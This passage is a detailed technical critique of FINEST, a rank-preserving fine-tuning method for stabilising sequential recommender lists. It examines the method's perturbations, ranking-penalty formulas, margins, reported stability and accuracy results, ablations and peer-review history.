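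Oh and colleagues aim to make a model trained on changed data reproduce the lists of the model trained on the original data. Their algorithm takes one base model and one training set, but it doesn't specify where the target lists should come from after the data change. Anyone who claims to have stabilised a recommender this way should say where those lists came from, because two models that start from the same parameters and aim at the same lists will naturally be more alike than two models trained separately from scratch.

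### Changing 1% of the data in each epoch

In step 2, FINEST picks interactions at random and does one of three things to each, with equal probability: it deletes the interaction, replaces its item, or inserts a new interaction just before it. The idea comes from image and language models, where randomly changing the training data can make a model less sensitive to such changes. The FINEST paper's introduction gives 0.1% as an example of how much to change, but the experiments use 1%, ten times the 0.1% that the researchers later change to test the finished model.

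On LastFM, 1% is about 11,600 plays per epoch, or 12 per listener. FINEST picks new plays each epoch, so the model trains on 50 different versions of the log. Even so, about 60% of the plays never change, because the chance that a play is never picked in 50 epochs is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605.

The models in these experiments read a user's latest 50 items, so by the same arithmetic, a case with a full history has about a 40% chance that at least one of those items has changed. Step 4 leaves out the "perturbed" cases, which could mean only those whose next item FINEST has edited, about 1% of the total, or could also include every case with an edit somewhere in its history, which could be 40%.

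The algorithm defines the excluded set as the perturbed interactions, which favours the narrow reading. Under the narrow reading, the penalty trains the model to give Ben the same list even if one of his last 50 songs is missing or wrong. Under the broad reading, the penalty applies only where his history is intact, and the changed data affect his list only through the parameters that all users share. An engineer who reimplements FINEST has to choose between the two readings.

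### Why the least popular item?

When FINEST inserts or replaces an item, the new item is always the least popular one in the dataset. Oh and colleagues chose it because it was the most disruptive choice in their 2022 study. The table uses the RBO between the old and new lists to compare it with the two other replacements they tried in their CASPER test on Foursquare.

| Replacement item | LSTM | TiSASRec | JODIE | LatentCross |
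|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.767 | 0.848 | 0.669 | 0.607 |
| Most popular | 0.756 | 0.848 | 0.611 | 0.544 |
| Least popular | 0.762 | 0.847 | 0.523 | 0.519 |

The least popular item was clearly the most disruptive for JODIE and LatentCross. The choice of item made no real difference for TiSASRec, and the most popular item was slightly more disruptive for LSTM. The main FINEST experiments use LSTM, TiSASRec and BERT4Rec, so the evidence for using the least popular item as filler comes mostly from models those experiments don't include.

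This filler is also unrealistic as an accident, because someone who taps the wrong song usually taps one on the screen, where the least popular song in the catalogue rarely appears. In *Stabilizing Recommendations by Rank-Preserving Fine-Tuning*, an earlier workshop version of the FINEST paper, Oh, Ustun and colleagues used the least popular item both in fine-tuning and in testing the finished model. Tests with insertions or replacements therefore measure how well a model handles the same item used in its fine-tuning.

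Always using the same filler may push that item up the rankings, a side effect that neither paper discusses. Two thirds of the changes add a copy of the filler. On LastFM, that is about 7,800 extra plays of one song in every epoch, while the average song has fewer than 1,200. On Foursquare, the filler is the least popular place, yet it gets about 37 times as many check-ins as the average place. The next-item loss trains the model to predict these additions as if they were real choices. The ranking penalty won't prevent the filler from rising, because it covers only the top 200 items of each reference list, which will rarely include the least popular item.

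An engineer should therefore check where the filler ranks after fine-tuning. If it has risen, two easy remedies to try are drawing each filler at random from the few hundred least popular items and giving zero weight to any training case in which the filler is the item to predict.

### The ranking penalty

For one training case, let $i_1, \dots, i_{2K}$ be the top 2*K* items in the reference list, where *K* is 100 in the experiments. Let $\Theta_F(i)$ be the score that the model now gives item *i*, before any conversion to probabilities. The penalty for that case is

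$$\mathcal{L}_{REG}(X_n)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max\big(\Theta_F(i_{k+1})-\Theta_F(i_k)+\lambda_1,\,0\big)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(\Theta_F(i_{k+K})-\Theta_F(i_k)+\lambda_2,\,0\big)$$

The left-hand sum is an ordering penalty. It compares each of the top *K* items with the one below it in the reference list. Each term is zero if the higher item still leads by at least λ₁, a margin the engineer sets. Otherwise, it equals the shortfall.

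The right-hand sum is an entry penalty, which should keep other items out of the top *K*. It pairs the next *K* items in the reference list, the competitors, with the top *K* items in order: item *K* + 1 with item 1, item *K* + 2 with item 2, and so on. A term is zero if the competitor's score is below its partner's by at least the margin λ₂.

In a small example, *K* = 2 and both margins are 0.1. Songs 1 to 4 are numbered in the order of Ben's reference list, and the model now scores them 2.0, 2.3, 1.9 and 2.1.

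| Comparison | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering: song 2 against song 1 | 2.3 − 2.0 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Entry: song 3 against song 1 | 1.9 − 2.0 + 0.1 = 0 | 0 |
| Entry: song 4 against song 2 | 2.1 − 2.3 + 0.1 = −0.1 | 0 |

The penalty is 0.4, and all of it comes from song 2 overtaking song 1. Training reduces it by raising song 1's score and lowering song 2's. Once song 2 drops below 2.2, song 4 is within 0.1 of it, and the entry penalty starts to push song 4 down as well.

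Because of the margins, the penalty can be above zero even when every item is in the right place. Fine-tuning starts from the base model, so at first the model's order on unchanged histories matches the reference lists exactly. But many neighbouring scores are less than 0.1 apart, and each such pair adds to the penalty. If seven songs in the top *K* have gaps of only 0.003 to 0.007 between them, as in the earlier example of near ties, their six comparisons add about 0.57 to the penalty.

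Training then widens the gaps between the scores. If the gaps grew to 0.1, the shifts of up to 0.01 that rearranged those seven songs could no longer swap any two of them. FINEST may therefore stabilise a list in two important ways, by widening near ties and by restoring the order when it changes.

### How much room the margins need

One hundred items in order, each at least 0.1 above the next, have 99 gaps between them. Their scores must span at least 9.9.

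With that range, the 100th song would have at most a 20,000th of the first song's probability, because a score 9.9 lower means a probability about 20,000 times smaller. The top ten songs would together have at least 63% of the probability, provided the rest of the catalogue stays below the top 100. But BERT4Rec's top ten on LastFM contains the listener's next song only about 32% of the time, so realistic probabilities for those ten songs would total about 32%.

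The next-item loss favours realistic probabilities and the penalty favours wide gaps, so they conflict even when the data haven't changed and every song is in the right position. The penalty probably won't reach zero. A smaller margin would reduce the conflict, and so would a smaller *K*, because ten items need a range of only 0.9.

This is also a reason not to preserve the whole list. Oh and colleagues add that users normally see only the top, and that ordering millions of items in every list would take too much computing. Computing is not a serious obstacle for small catalogues, because the ordering penalty compares only neighbouring items. A full LastFM list needs 999 comparisons, while both sums at *K* = 100 need 199. But at a margin of 0.1, the scores of 1,000 songs would have to span 99.9, and those of Foursquare's 5,597 places 560.

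### A zero penalty with the wrong top two

Suppose the model scores the same four songs 3.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 1.5. Song 1 scores 1.0 above song 2, so the ordering penalty is zero. Song 3 scores 0.5 below song 1, and song 4 scores 0.5 below song 2, so the entry penalty is also zero. But the model now ranks the songs 1, 3, 2, 4, so song 3 has replaced song 2 in the top two without adding to either penalty.

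This happens because FINEST compares song 3 only with song 1, so song 3 can pass song 2 without penalty. With *K* = 100, the item in 101st place only has to stay below the first item, the 102nd below the second, and so on. At worst, the top ten could become reference items 1, 101, 2, 102, 3, 103, 4, 104, 5 and 105 with zero penalty, and half of the items the user saw before would be gone.

A simple repair is to compare every competitor with item *K*, the lowest item that belongs in the top *K*:

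$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(\Theta_F(i_{K+k})-\Theta_F(i_K)+\lambda_2,\,0\big)$$

In the example, song 3 now adds 2.5 − 2.0 + 0.1 = 0.6. When the ordering penalty is zero, item *K* has the lowest score in the top *K*, so any competitor that stays below it also stays below the rest of the top *K*. The number of comparisons doesn't change. The counterexample and the repair follow from the formula but don't come from the FINEST papers, and the repair still needs testing on a real recommender.

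The repaired version still ignores items ranked below the top 2*K* in the reference list. On LastFM, 800 of the 1,000 songs never appear in a given case's penalty, so any of them could rise to first place without increasing the penalty. A stricter version would find the highest-scoring item outside the reference top *K* and compare it with item *K*. This should take little extra computation, because the next-item loss already requires a score for every item in the catalogue. If both penalties were then zero, the model's top *K* would match the reference list exactly for that training case.

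With *K* = 100, the original pairing is probably less harmful than the worst case suggests. The songs most likely to enter Ben's top ten are those that were just below it, which the ordering penalty already covers. A song from 101st place would have to climb more than 90 places. The danger is greater if an engineer sets *K* to 10 to save time, because the competitors are then the items in places 11 to 20, which are the most likely to move up.

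### Nearby competitors or random ones?

FINEST's penalty uses almost the same two sums that Yue, He and colleagues (2021) used in *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* to train a copy of a recommender when they could see only its top-100 lists. They drew the competitors at random from the catalogue, whereas FINEST takes the next *K* items in the reference list. They also divided each sum by its number of terms.

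Oh and colleagues argue that random competitors do little to protect the top of the list if they come from far down it. Keeping a song from 900th place below Ben's favourite is easy and teaches the model almost nothing. The argument is strong when the catalogue is large, because 100 random draws from a million products would almost never include the product in 101st place.

It is weaker for the datasets in the FINEST paper. If the program draws 100 new competitors for each case in every epoch, a given song outside the top 100 on LastFM is almost certain to be drawn at least once in 50 epochs. On Foursquare, a given place has about a 60% chance.

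Random draws also avoid two of FINEST's weaknesses. They include items from below the top 2*K*, and they pair a competitor with a different item each time it is drawn. FINEST's pairs are fixed, so it compares the item in 101st place only with the item in first place. An engineer could combine the two methods by taking half the competitors from just below the top *K* and half from the rest of the catalogue.

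Yue and colleagues also used much larger margins, from 0.5 to 1.5 depending on the dataset. With their ordering margin of 0.75 on MovieLens 1M, the scores of 100 items would have to span more than 74. This wide range may matter less for them, because they wanted only to imitate the lists, while FINEST also has to keep predicting users' real choices.

### Adding the penalty to the loss

FINEST adds up the penalty over all the unperturbed cases and combines it with the next-item loss, $\mathcal{L}$:

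$$\mathcal{L}_{FINEST}=\mathcal{L}+\lambda\sum_{X_n\in X_{train}\setminus X_{pert}}\mathcal{L}_{REG}(X_n)$$

$X_{pert}$ is the set of perturbed cases in the current epoch. FINEST leaves them out because they may have no reference list. For example, the base model never saw a case that ends in an inserted song. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts, and the experiments use λ = 1. Oh and colleagues keep the next-item loss in the formula because a model trained on the penalty alone might become less accurate.

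At λ = 1 the ordering penalty is strong. Suppose Ben's true next song is 30th in the reference list and the model gives it a probability of 0.02. The next-item loss pushes the song's score up with a strength of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. Once that score comes within 0.1 of the 29th song's, the ordering penalty pushes it down with a strength of λ = 1. If this were the only training case, the song could rise only by lifting the songs above it too, so it could never overtake them, though it could with λ = 0.5.

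In a real model, all cases share the same parameters, so the outcome for one case also depends on the others. The calculation still shows why the choice of λ affects accuracy as well as stability.

The strength of the penalty also depends on *K*, because FINEST sums the comparisons instead of averaging them. If the top 200 songs in a case were all tied, the 199 comparisons would add up to 19.9, while the next-item loss for a model that guesses at random among 1,000 songs is 6.9. Doubling *K* roughly doubles the number of comparisons, so an engineer who changes *K* should tune λ again. Averaging the comparisons, as Yue and colleagues do, would make the best λ depend less on *K*.

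### Why not train from scratch?

An engineer could instead apply the penalty from the start of training. Oh and colleagues give three reasons for fine-tuning a finished model:

- Earlier studies of robust recommenders found that such methods work best once a model has started to overfit, meaning that it has begun to learn quirks of its training data.
- Good reference lists can only come from a model that has finished training.
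- Operators can fine-tune a model that is already in use, which may have taken a lot of training.

A new model could learn from reference lists that an older model produced, so the need for good lists doesn't by itself require fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also helps stability because it starts from the old parameters. A new model usually starts from new random ones, and that change alone can replace much of a user's top 20.

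### Settings and running time

Oh and colleagues chose the settings specific to FINEST by trying combinations on validation data. They also varied four of these settings one at a time, using BERT4Rec on LastFM with CASPER's deletions.

| Setting | Value | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions changed per epoch | 1% | Higher values can reduce accuracy |
| Items from each reference list | 200 (*K* = 100) | A small *K* adds little stability, and a large one takes more computing |
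| Penalty weight λ | 1.0 | Lower values weaken the penalty, and high ones can reduce accuracy |
| Fine-tuning epochs | 50 | Stability and accuracy level off at about 50 |
| Margins λ₁ and λ₂ | 0.1 each | Not among the four |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | Not among the four |

These values are a starting point for other services. On LastFM, 200 items are a fifth of the catalogue, but in a shop with a million products they are 0.02%. The right margin also depends on the model, because some models spread their scores more widely. An engineer can check the gaps between neighbouring scores in the base model before choosing a margin.

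FINEST took 6.6 hours on MovieLens-10M, which has 72,000 users and 10,000 films. It took 9.7 hours on Steam, a video game dataset with 2.6 million users, 15,000 items and 7.8 million interactions. If those times cover 50 epochs of fine-tuning, each epoch took about 8 minutes on MovieLens-10M and 12 on Steam. Oh and colleagues say the time grows almost in proportion to the numbers of interactions and items. Steam has fewer interactions than MovieLens-10M, but 50% more items and 36 times as many users.

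The experiments ran on a machine with five Nvidia A100 graphics cards, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. If FINEST used all five cards throughout, the two runs took 33 and 48.5 card-hours.

A service that retrains its recommender every night would have to fit this fine-tuning in after the normal training, or fine-tune yesterday's model on today's log instead of retraining it. Checking the result would take even longer, because the test plan described earlier needs 36 training runs. If each run also needed 9.7 hours of fine-tuning, that would add 349 hours, or more than two weeks, on the same machine.

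## How much stability the method has been shown to add

Oh and colleagues tested FINEST on three models (TiSASRec, BERT4Rec and LSTM) and three datasets (LastFM, Foursquare and Reddit). They changed 0.1% of the training interactions, about 1,160 plays on LastFM and 170 check-ins on Foursquare, and compared the recommendation lists with and without the change. Each score is an average of three runs.

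The compared lists come from the last tenth of each user's history, which the models never saw in training. FINEST has no reference lists for those cases, so it can't score well by memorising the lists it trained on.

Oh and colleagues compared FINEST with five other ways of fine-tuning the same models:

- Random changes 1% of the interactions in each epoch and continues the usual next-item training. It amounts to FINEST without the ranking penalty.
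- Earliest-Random and Latest-Random do the same but pick interactions from only the first or last tenth of the training data.
- APT (adversarial poisoning training) fine-tunes the model on altered training data that includes fake users.
- ACAE adds noise during training, in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

The table shows the Jaccard similarity of top-10 lists after deletions. The last column gives FINEST's score as the average number of items that stay in a user's top ten.

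| Data and deletions | Model | No fine-tuning | Best of the five | FINEST | Items kept with FINEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, random | TiSASRec | 0.275 | 0.302 | 0.659 | 6.6–7.9 |
| | BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.380 | 0.482 | 4.8–6.5 |
| | LSTM | 0.269 | 0.300 | 0.590 | 5.9–7.4 |
| LastFM, CASPER | TiSASRec | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.519 | 5.2–6.8 |
| | BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.367 | 0.476 | 4.8–6.4 |
| | LSTM | 0.172 | 0.169 | 0.335 | 3.4–5.0 |
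| Foursquare, random | TiSASRec | 0.273 | 0.297 | 0.651 | 6.5–7.9 |
| | BERT4Rec | 0.354 | 0.428 | 0.508 | 5.1–6.7 |
| | LSTM | 0.168 | 0.177 | 0.412 | 4.1–5.8 |
| Foursquare, CASPER | TiSASRec | 0.284 | 0.325 | 0.650 | 6.5–7.9 |
| | BERT4Rec | 0.357 | 0.417 | 0.506 | 5.1–6.7 |
| | LSTM | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.217 | 2.2–3.6 |

FINEST has the best score in every row, and Oh and colleagues report that every lead is statistically significant. They don't publish the spread between runs, but the leads are large. With three runs per method, even the smallest lead, 0.08 for BERT4Rec on Foursquare, would be significant in a one-tailed test unless the scores had a standard deviation above roughly 0.046.

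FINEST helps some models much more than others. With it, TiSASRec keeps about twice as many of its top ten recommendations as it does without it. BERT4Rec, the most accurate of the three models, is the most stable without FINEST but much less stable than TiSASRec with it. LSTM improves a lot after random deletions on LastFM, but after CASPER's deletions on Foursquare, its users still lose most of their top ten places. The RBO for those LSTM lists is 0.736, which suggests much more stability, probably because this version of RBO gives equal weight to every depth of a list of 5,597 places.

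On Reddit, Oh and colleagues compare the methods only for BERT4Rec. FINEST was again the most stable.

### Why the other methods gain so little

Oh and colleagues' explanation is that the other five methods have no term that preserves the list. They train the model only to predict the true next item, on altered data or embeddings. If the song Ben plays next is at the top of his list both before and after a change to the log, such a method has met its objective, even if the nine songs below it have all changed.

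This fits TiSASRec and LSTM well. For both, the best of the five other methods never achieved more than 11% of FINEST's gain in Jaccard. After CASPER's deletions on LastFM, all five left LSTM slightly less stable than it was without fine-tuning.

It fits BERT4Rec less well, because the best of the five achieved between 32% and 48% of FINEST's gain on that model. Further training on slightly different versions of the log evidently makes BERT4Rec's lists more alike without any ranking penalty. A team that uses BERT4Rec could try this training first, since it needs no stored lists.

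Two of the five are also adaptations. APT was built for matrix factorisation, an older type of recommender that ignores the order of a user's history, so Oh and colleagues replaced its generator of fake users with the one by Yue and colleagues. For ACAE, they added the noise to the embeddings of a user's past items instead of to the model's parameters. Poor results for these versions are weak evidence about how well the originals work.

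A more serious gap is that none of the five comparison methods trains towards a reference list. Yue and colleagues' ranking penalty, which is almost the same as FINEST's but draws its competitors at random, would have been an obvious addition. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some methods for copying another model's rankings could be adapted to this task, but consider them unsuitable because they may sacrifice next-item accuracy. The comparison therefore shows that training towards reference lists helps a great deal, but not that FINEST's penalty is the best way to do it.

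### Insertions, replacements and larger changes

The 2023 workshop version of the paper has results for other kinds of edit. Oh and colleagues tested BERT4Rec on LastFM with five ways of choosing which interactions to change. One of them, Data-free, edits the histories of the real users who most resemble harmful fake ones. Each cell shows RBO without FINEST, then with it.

| Interactions chosen | Insertion | Replacement | Deletion |
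|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 → 0.83 | 0.91 → 0.94 | 0.75 → 0.84 |
| From the first tenth of histories | 0.75 → 0.84 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
| From the last tenth | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.88 → 0.91 | 0.75 → 0.84 |
| By Data-free | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.75 → 0.84 |
| By CASPER | 0.75 → 0.84 | 0.84 → 0.88 | 0.75 → 0.83 |

FINEST improves stability in all 15 cases. The insertion and replacement results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the test uses the same filler item (the least popular one) as the fine-tuning. The deletion results don't have this problem, and the gains there are just as large.

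Without FINEST, the scores for insertions and deletions are all 0.75 or 0.76, regardless of which interactions were inserted or deleted, while those for replacements range from 0.84 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues suggest that replacing an item disturbs the construction of the training sequences less than adding or removing one does.

Shifted random numbers could also explain the pattern. Every change except a replacement moves rows in the log, so those rows are paired with different random numbers in training. BERT4Rec may be especially sensitive to this because it also uses random numbers to choose which items to blank out in training. If this is the cause, a new seed would give roughly 0.75 on this dataset, and the choice of missing plays has little effect on that value.

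Oh and colleagues also increased CASPER's deletions from 0.1% to 10% of the training data, again with BERT4Rec on LastFM. Deleting 10% removes about 116,000 plays, or 119 per listener. RBO was higher with FINEST at every deletion size they tried. They don't report top-10 Jaccard for this test, so it doesn't show how many of a listener's top 10 recommended songs would stay the same after losing that much data.

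In the largest test with a published score, which used Steam video game data, FINEST raised BERT4Rec's RBO after random perturbations from 0.763 to 0.853. This is weak evidence about what Steam's users would see. If RBO gives every depth equal weight here too, the first ten of the 15,000 places determine only about 0.6% of the score. The perturbation also changes very few users' data, since 0.1% of Steam's 7.8 million interactions can belong to at most 0.3% of its 2.6 million users. Oh and colleagues say that FINEST also improved stability on MovieLens-10M but give no score.

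### Users with inaccurate recommendations

FINEST also narrows the gap in stability between users with accurate and inaccurate recommendations. After CASPER's deletions on LastFM, BERT4Rec's stability score without FINEST was 143% higher for high-accuracy listeners than for the fifth of listeners with the lowest MRR. With FINEST, it was 62% higher.

These figures almost certainly refer to top-10 Jaccard, because if two shuffled lists already have an RBO of about 0.5, one group's RBO can hardly be more than double another's.

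A relative gap can shrink a lot while the absolute gap barely changes. Suppose the average of the two groups' stability scores equals the average for all listeners, which was 0.316 without FINEST and 0.476 with it. The low-accuracy group's score would then have risen from 0.18 to 0.36, and the high-accuracy group's from 0.45 to 0.59. Doubling the low-accuracy group's score is a real benefit, but the absolute gap would narrow only from 0.26 to 0.23, and that group's recommendations would still be less stable with FINEST than the high-accuracy group's were without it.

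This result covers one model, one dataset and one kind of deletion. A service would have to repeat the measurement to make the same claim about its own users, and it should publish both groups' scores instead of the percentage.

### One set of reference lists or two?

What FINEST's scores mean depends on whether the two models in each comparison share one set of reference lists, and neither version of the paper makes this completely clear.

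Suppose an engineer trains a base model on each log, saves that model's own lists and fine-tunes the model to preserve them. A Jaccard score of 0.659 would then be remarkable, because it would mean that a music service could retrain from scratch every night, keep nothing from the night before, and still show Ben most of the same songs.

If both models instead use the lists of the base model trained on the original log, the score shows only that fine-tuning can carry an existing order over to a model trained on slightly different data. That is still useful to a service that keeps its earlier lists. However, the same service could get a perfect score by not retraining at all, so the result matters only if the new model also learns something from the new data. The comparison with the other five methods would also be unfair, because FINEST would have had access to the lists that score well on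 the test.

The results suggest that the two models were fine-tuned with shared lists. On LastFM, TiSASRec's original models had at most 4.3 of their top ten songs in common on average, and the fine-tuned ones had up to 7.9. With separate lists, the penalty would have trained each model to keep the songs on which the two disagreed. To go from four shared songs to eight, the models would have to replace at least four songs between them, and each new song would have to be on the other model's list, which neither model has information about. Extra training alone seems unlikely to explain the increase, because the Random method includes the same extra training and raised TiSASRec's score only from 0.275 to 0.295.

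Oh and colleagues say they aim to reproduce the original model's lists, which also fits this reading. But an engineer who ran their algorithm as printed, separately on each log, would get two sets of lists.

The code that Oh and colleagues released with the 2022 study covers CASPER's perturbations but not the fine-tuning, so it doesn't settle the question. A journal reviewer of the FINEST paper asked what "original rank lists" meant and could not think of a real situation in which someone would train a model on all the data and then perturb that same data.

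An engineer can find out what FINEST does for a particular model by fine-tuning one base model on the original log and comparing it with each of these:

| Second model | What a high similarity would show |
|---|---|
| Base model trained on the changed log, fine-tuned towards its own lists | Retraining from scratch gives stable lists |
| The same base model, fine-tuned towards the original base model's lists | Stored lists carry the old order over |
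| The original base model, fine-tuned on the changed log with no ranking penalty | A shared starting point is enough |
| Base model trained on the original log with a new seed, fine-tuned towards the original base model's lists | FINEST also removes differences that come from the seed |

If the score is low only when the compared models have separate lists, FINEST preserves an old order, and the operator has to store the old lists and reuse them at every retraining.

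### How the scores compare with a new seed

Oh and colleagues don't report a reseeding level. They ran each experiment with three seeds, so they could have measured it by comparing the three original models with each other, without training any more.

Betello and colleagues reported the nearest figure, a Jaccard similarity of 0.267, after retraining SASRec, a close relative of TiSASRec, with a different random seed on Foursquare check-ins from Tokyo. TiSASRec scored 0.273 on Oh and colleagues' Foursquare data after random deletions. The two scores come from different data and list lengths, so their closeness may be a coincidence, but similar scores would be expected if deleting 0.1% of the log has much the same effect as changing the seed.

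In that case, FINEST's 0.651 would be far above the reseeding level. Two fine-tuned models trained on different logs would be more alike than two ordinary models trained on the same log with different seeds. A model can't learn another model's random choices from the log, so the similarity would have to come from something else, such as shared reference lists. The benefit also wouldn't be limited to noisy clicks. A service could use the method to keep its lists steady when it changes the seed, and perhaps when it moves to new graphics cards.

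### What the reviewers found

Oh and colleagues published the final version of the paper in *ACM Transactions on Knowledge Discovery from Data* in 2024, and the paper's reviews are public. In the first round, all three reviewers asked for minor revisions. One pointed out that the newest of the three models dated from 2020, and Oh and colleagues later replaced LSTM with LRURec, a recommender from 2024. Another asked for FRBO instead of RBO.

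In the next round, the reviewer who had asked for FRBO requested a major revision. The reviewer had run the code for almost all the models, on several datasets and two machines, and got results that differed from the paper's and supported different conclusions. The reviewer asked Oh and colleagues to provide working code and fix the random seeds so that anyone could repeat the results exactly.

In the last round, a reviewer, evidently the same person, wrote that the reproducibility problem was solved and recommended publication, but still asked for FRBO over the top 20. A second reviewer didn't find the ranking penalty especially novel but considered the method effective.

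This counts in FINEST's favour, since few recommender papers get a reviewer who reruns the experiments. But the reviews leave out how large the mismatch was, what caused it, and which results the reviewer eventually reproduced. The request for fixed seeds suggests that the scores may vary with the seed. If so, fixing the seeds lets other people reproduce the published numbers, but those numbers may not be typical of other seeds.

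The scores for TiSASRec, BERT4Rec and LSTM predate this exchange. They are the same in the 2023 workshop paper and in the preprint that Oh and colleagues posted in February 2024 and have not updated since. Where the preprint and the journal differ, the journal's tables are the better source for FINEST's results.

No independent team appears to have published a replication. A good first one would test TiSASRec on Foursquare, because the dataset is small and the reported effect is large. Running it with ten seeds instead of three would show how much the result varies.

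## What stability costs in next-item accuracy

A music service that always shows every listener the same ten bestsellers has perfectly stable recommendations, but its Recall@10 is only the share of all plays that go to those ten songs. A service that never retrains its model also gets a perfect stability score. Yoo, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy lost without retraining in *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems*. They trained a recommender based on a language model using older Amazon reviews, then used newer reviews to test how often a customer's next product was among the model's top five recommendations. Compared with a version they kept updating, the model that was never retrained scored 5% lower for films and television, 8% lower for musical instruments and 42% lower for books.

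Oh and colleagues report that FINEST does not reduce next-item accuracy and even improves it somewhat. This is surprising because the two parts of its loss can conflict.

### How the penalty holds back the right song

The conflict arises when the song Ben played next isn't first in his reference list. The derivation below shows how strong the conflict is. It uses FINEST's printed loss but doesn't come from the FINEST papers. For simplicity, it assumes that training can move every score freely and that Ben's case is the only one.

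Let $s_i$ be the score of song *i* and $p_i$ the probability that the model computes from the scores. If song *y* came next, the next-item loss is $-\ln p_y$, and its slopes are

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p_y)}{\partial s_y} = p_y-1, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\ln p_y)}{\partial s_j} = p_j \quad (j\neq y)$$

Training moves each score against its slope, so it pushes the true song's score up with a force of $1-p_y$, which is always below 1, and every other song *j*'s score down with a force of $p_j$. When two neighbouring songs' scores are closer than the margin of 0.1, the ordering penalty pushes the lower one down and the higher one up, each with a force of λ.

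Suppose the true song is fifth in the reference list. At the recommended λ of 1, it can't overtake the fourth song, for the same reason as the song in 30th place in the earlier example, so the top five can only rise together. In the end all five share nearly all the probability, with their scores 0.1 apart, and the true song's share is

$$\frac{e^{-0.4}}{1+e^{-0.1}+e^{-0.2}+e^{-0.3}+e^{-0.4}} = 0.16$$

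Without the penalty, its probability could approach 1. The same calculation for other positions gives:

| True song's place in the reference list | Highest probability it can reach at λ = 1 | It can reach first place if λ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | any value |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.006 | 0.91 |

In a real model, many cases share the same parameters, which can make the penalty even more dominant. Suppose 100 listeners have the same history as Ben, and 20 of them played song E next while 10 played song F. The reference list has F just above E, and the model currently gives each a probability of 0.15. Over the 100 cases, the next-item loss pushes E up with a total force of 20 − 15 = 5 and F down with the same force. The penalty can push back with a force of 100λ, so a λ of 0.05 would be enough to keep E from passing F, even though listeners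 chose E twice as often.

The penalty ignores songs outside the top 200 of the reference list, so a new release could reach the top of Ben's list more easily than a song that was already fifth.

### The reported accuracy

Oh and colleagues compared next-item accuracy before and after fine-tuning, using the original, unperturbed training data.

| Data | Model | MRR | Recall@10 | Statistically significant? |
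|---|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | TiSASRec | 0.154 → 0.164 | 0.277 → 0.299 | Yes |
| | BERT4Rec | 0.158 → 0.168 | 0.318 → 0.343 | Yes |
| | LSTM | 0.156 → 0.169 | 0.235 → 0.252 | Yes |
| Foursquare | TiSASRec | 0.082 → 0.088 | 0.137 → 0.143 | No |
| | BERT4Rec | 0.162 → 0.175 | 0.267 → 0.283 | Yes |
| | LSTM | 0.096 → 0.102 | 0.166 → 0.174 | No |

All 12 scores were higher with FINEST than with the base model alone, MRR by 6% to 8% and Recall@10 by 4% to 8%. For BERT4Rec on LastFM, the top-ten list included the correct next item in 25 more of every 1,000 predictions. The results are good evidence that FINEST did not reduce accuracy on these datasets.

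One likely reason the conflict did so little harm is that the penalty applies to training cases, which the base model has already learned from. If it ranks the true next item first in most of them, the two parts of the loss rarely conflict. An engineer can check this before fine-tuning by counting how often the true next item is first in the reference lists. The lower that share is, the more the penalty may reduce accuracy.

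These results also come from reference lists that the base model made from the same log. They don't show how accurate a model would be if it learned from new data while FINEST kept its recommendations close to last month's lists.

### Where the gain comes from

Oh and colleagues attribute the gain to "data augmentation and cleaning". Training on many slightly altered copies of the data, known as augmentation, makes individual histories harder to memorise. This explanation is plausible, since FINEST alters the log in a new way in each of its 50 epochs. Cleaning is a less plausible explanation, because random deletion removes genuine plays at the same rate as accidental ones, and two thirds of FINEST's changes add a false play.

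The penalty could also help through self-distillation, which means training a model on its own earlier output. The reference list ranks the near misses and the next-item loss doesn't, so the list contains more information about Ben's taste. A third possibility is that the base model needed more training.

Oh and colleagues removed parts of FINEST one at a time and tested BERT4Rec on LastFM. They measured stability using CASPER's deletions. The figures are from the 2023 workshop paper.

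| Version | RBO | Top-10 Jaccard | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.754 | 0.316 | 0.1580 | 0.318 |
| No simulated perturbations | 0.812 | 0.435 | 0.1634 | 0.332 |
| No ranking penalty | 0.773 | 0.366 | 0.1665 | 0.337 |
| No ordering penalty | 0.827 | 0.466 | 0.1663 | 0.338 |
| No entry penalty | 0.796 | 0.425 | 0.1713 | 0.351 |
| Full FINEST | 0.832 | 0.476 | 0.1682 | 0.343 |

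Simulated perturbations without any ranking penalty raised MRR by 0.0085, more than 80% of FINEST's total gain of 0.0102. The penalty without perturbations raised it by 0.0054. These gains add up to 0.0139, more than the total, so they must overlap. The overlap could come from the 50 extra epochs of training that both versions include. If the effects add up, the extra epochs alone account for 0.0139 − 0.0102 = 0.0037, over a third of the total gain.

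That estimate is rough. An easy, direct test would be to train the base model for 50 more epochs with no perturbations and no penalty, but the comparison doesn't include this control. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the gain a team would get just by training longer.

### The price of the entry penalty

FINEST without the entry penalty was the most accurate version in the table. Adding the penalty lowered MRR from 0.1713 to 0.1682 and raised RBO from 0.796 to 0.832. About eight fewer top-ten lists per 1,000 included the correct next song (Recall@10). With the penalty, listeners' top-ten lists kept an average of about half a song more after the deletions.

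Stability therefore reduces accuracy here relative to the most accurate version, but not relative to the base model. A team that has already decided to fine-tune should compare against the most accurate version, since it could use that version instead.

MRR was higher with the ordering penalty than without it, whether or not the entry penalty was present. The derivation would suggest the opposite, because the ordering penalty holds back a true song in fifth place. The reason may be that the true song is usually already first in the training cases, so the ordering penalty mostly sorts the near misses.

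The differences between versions are small. With three runs each, a gap of 0.0031 in MRR is significant only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 0.0014, or 0.8% of MRR. In some of Betello and colleagues' tests, a new seed alone changed accuracy by more than that. It is plausible that stability lowers accuracy, but the loss could easily be half or twice as large as the one measured.

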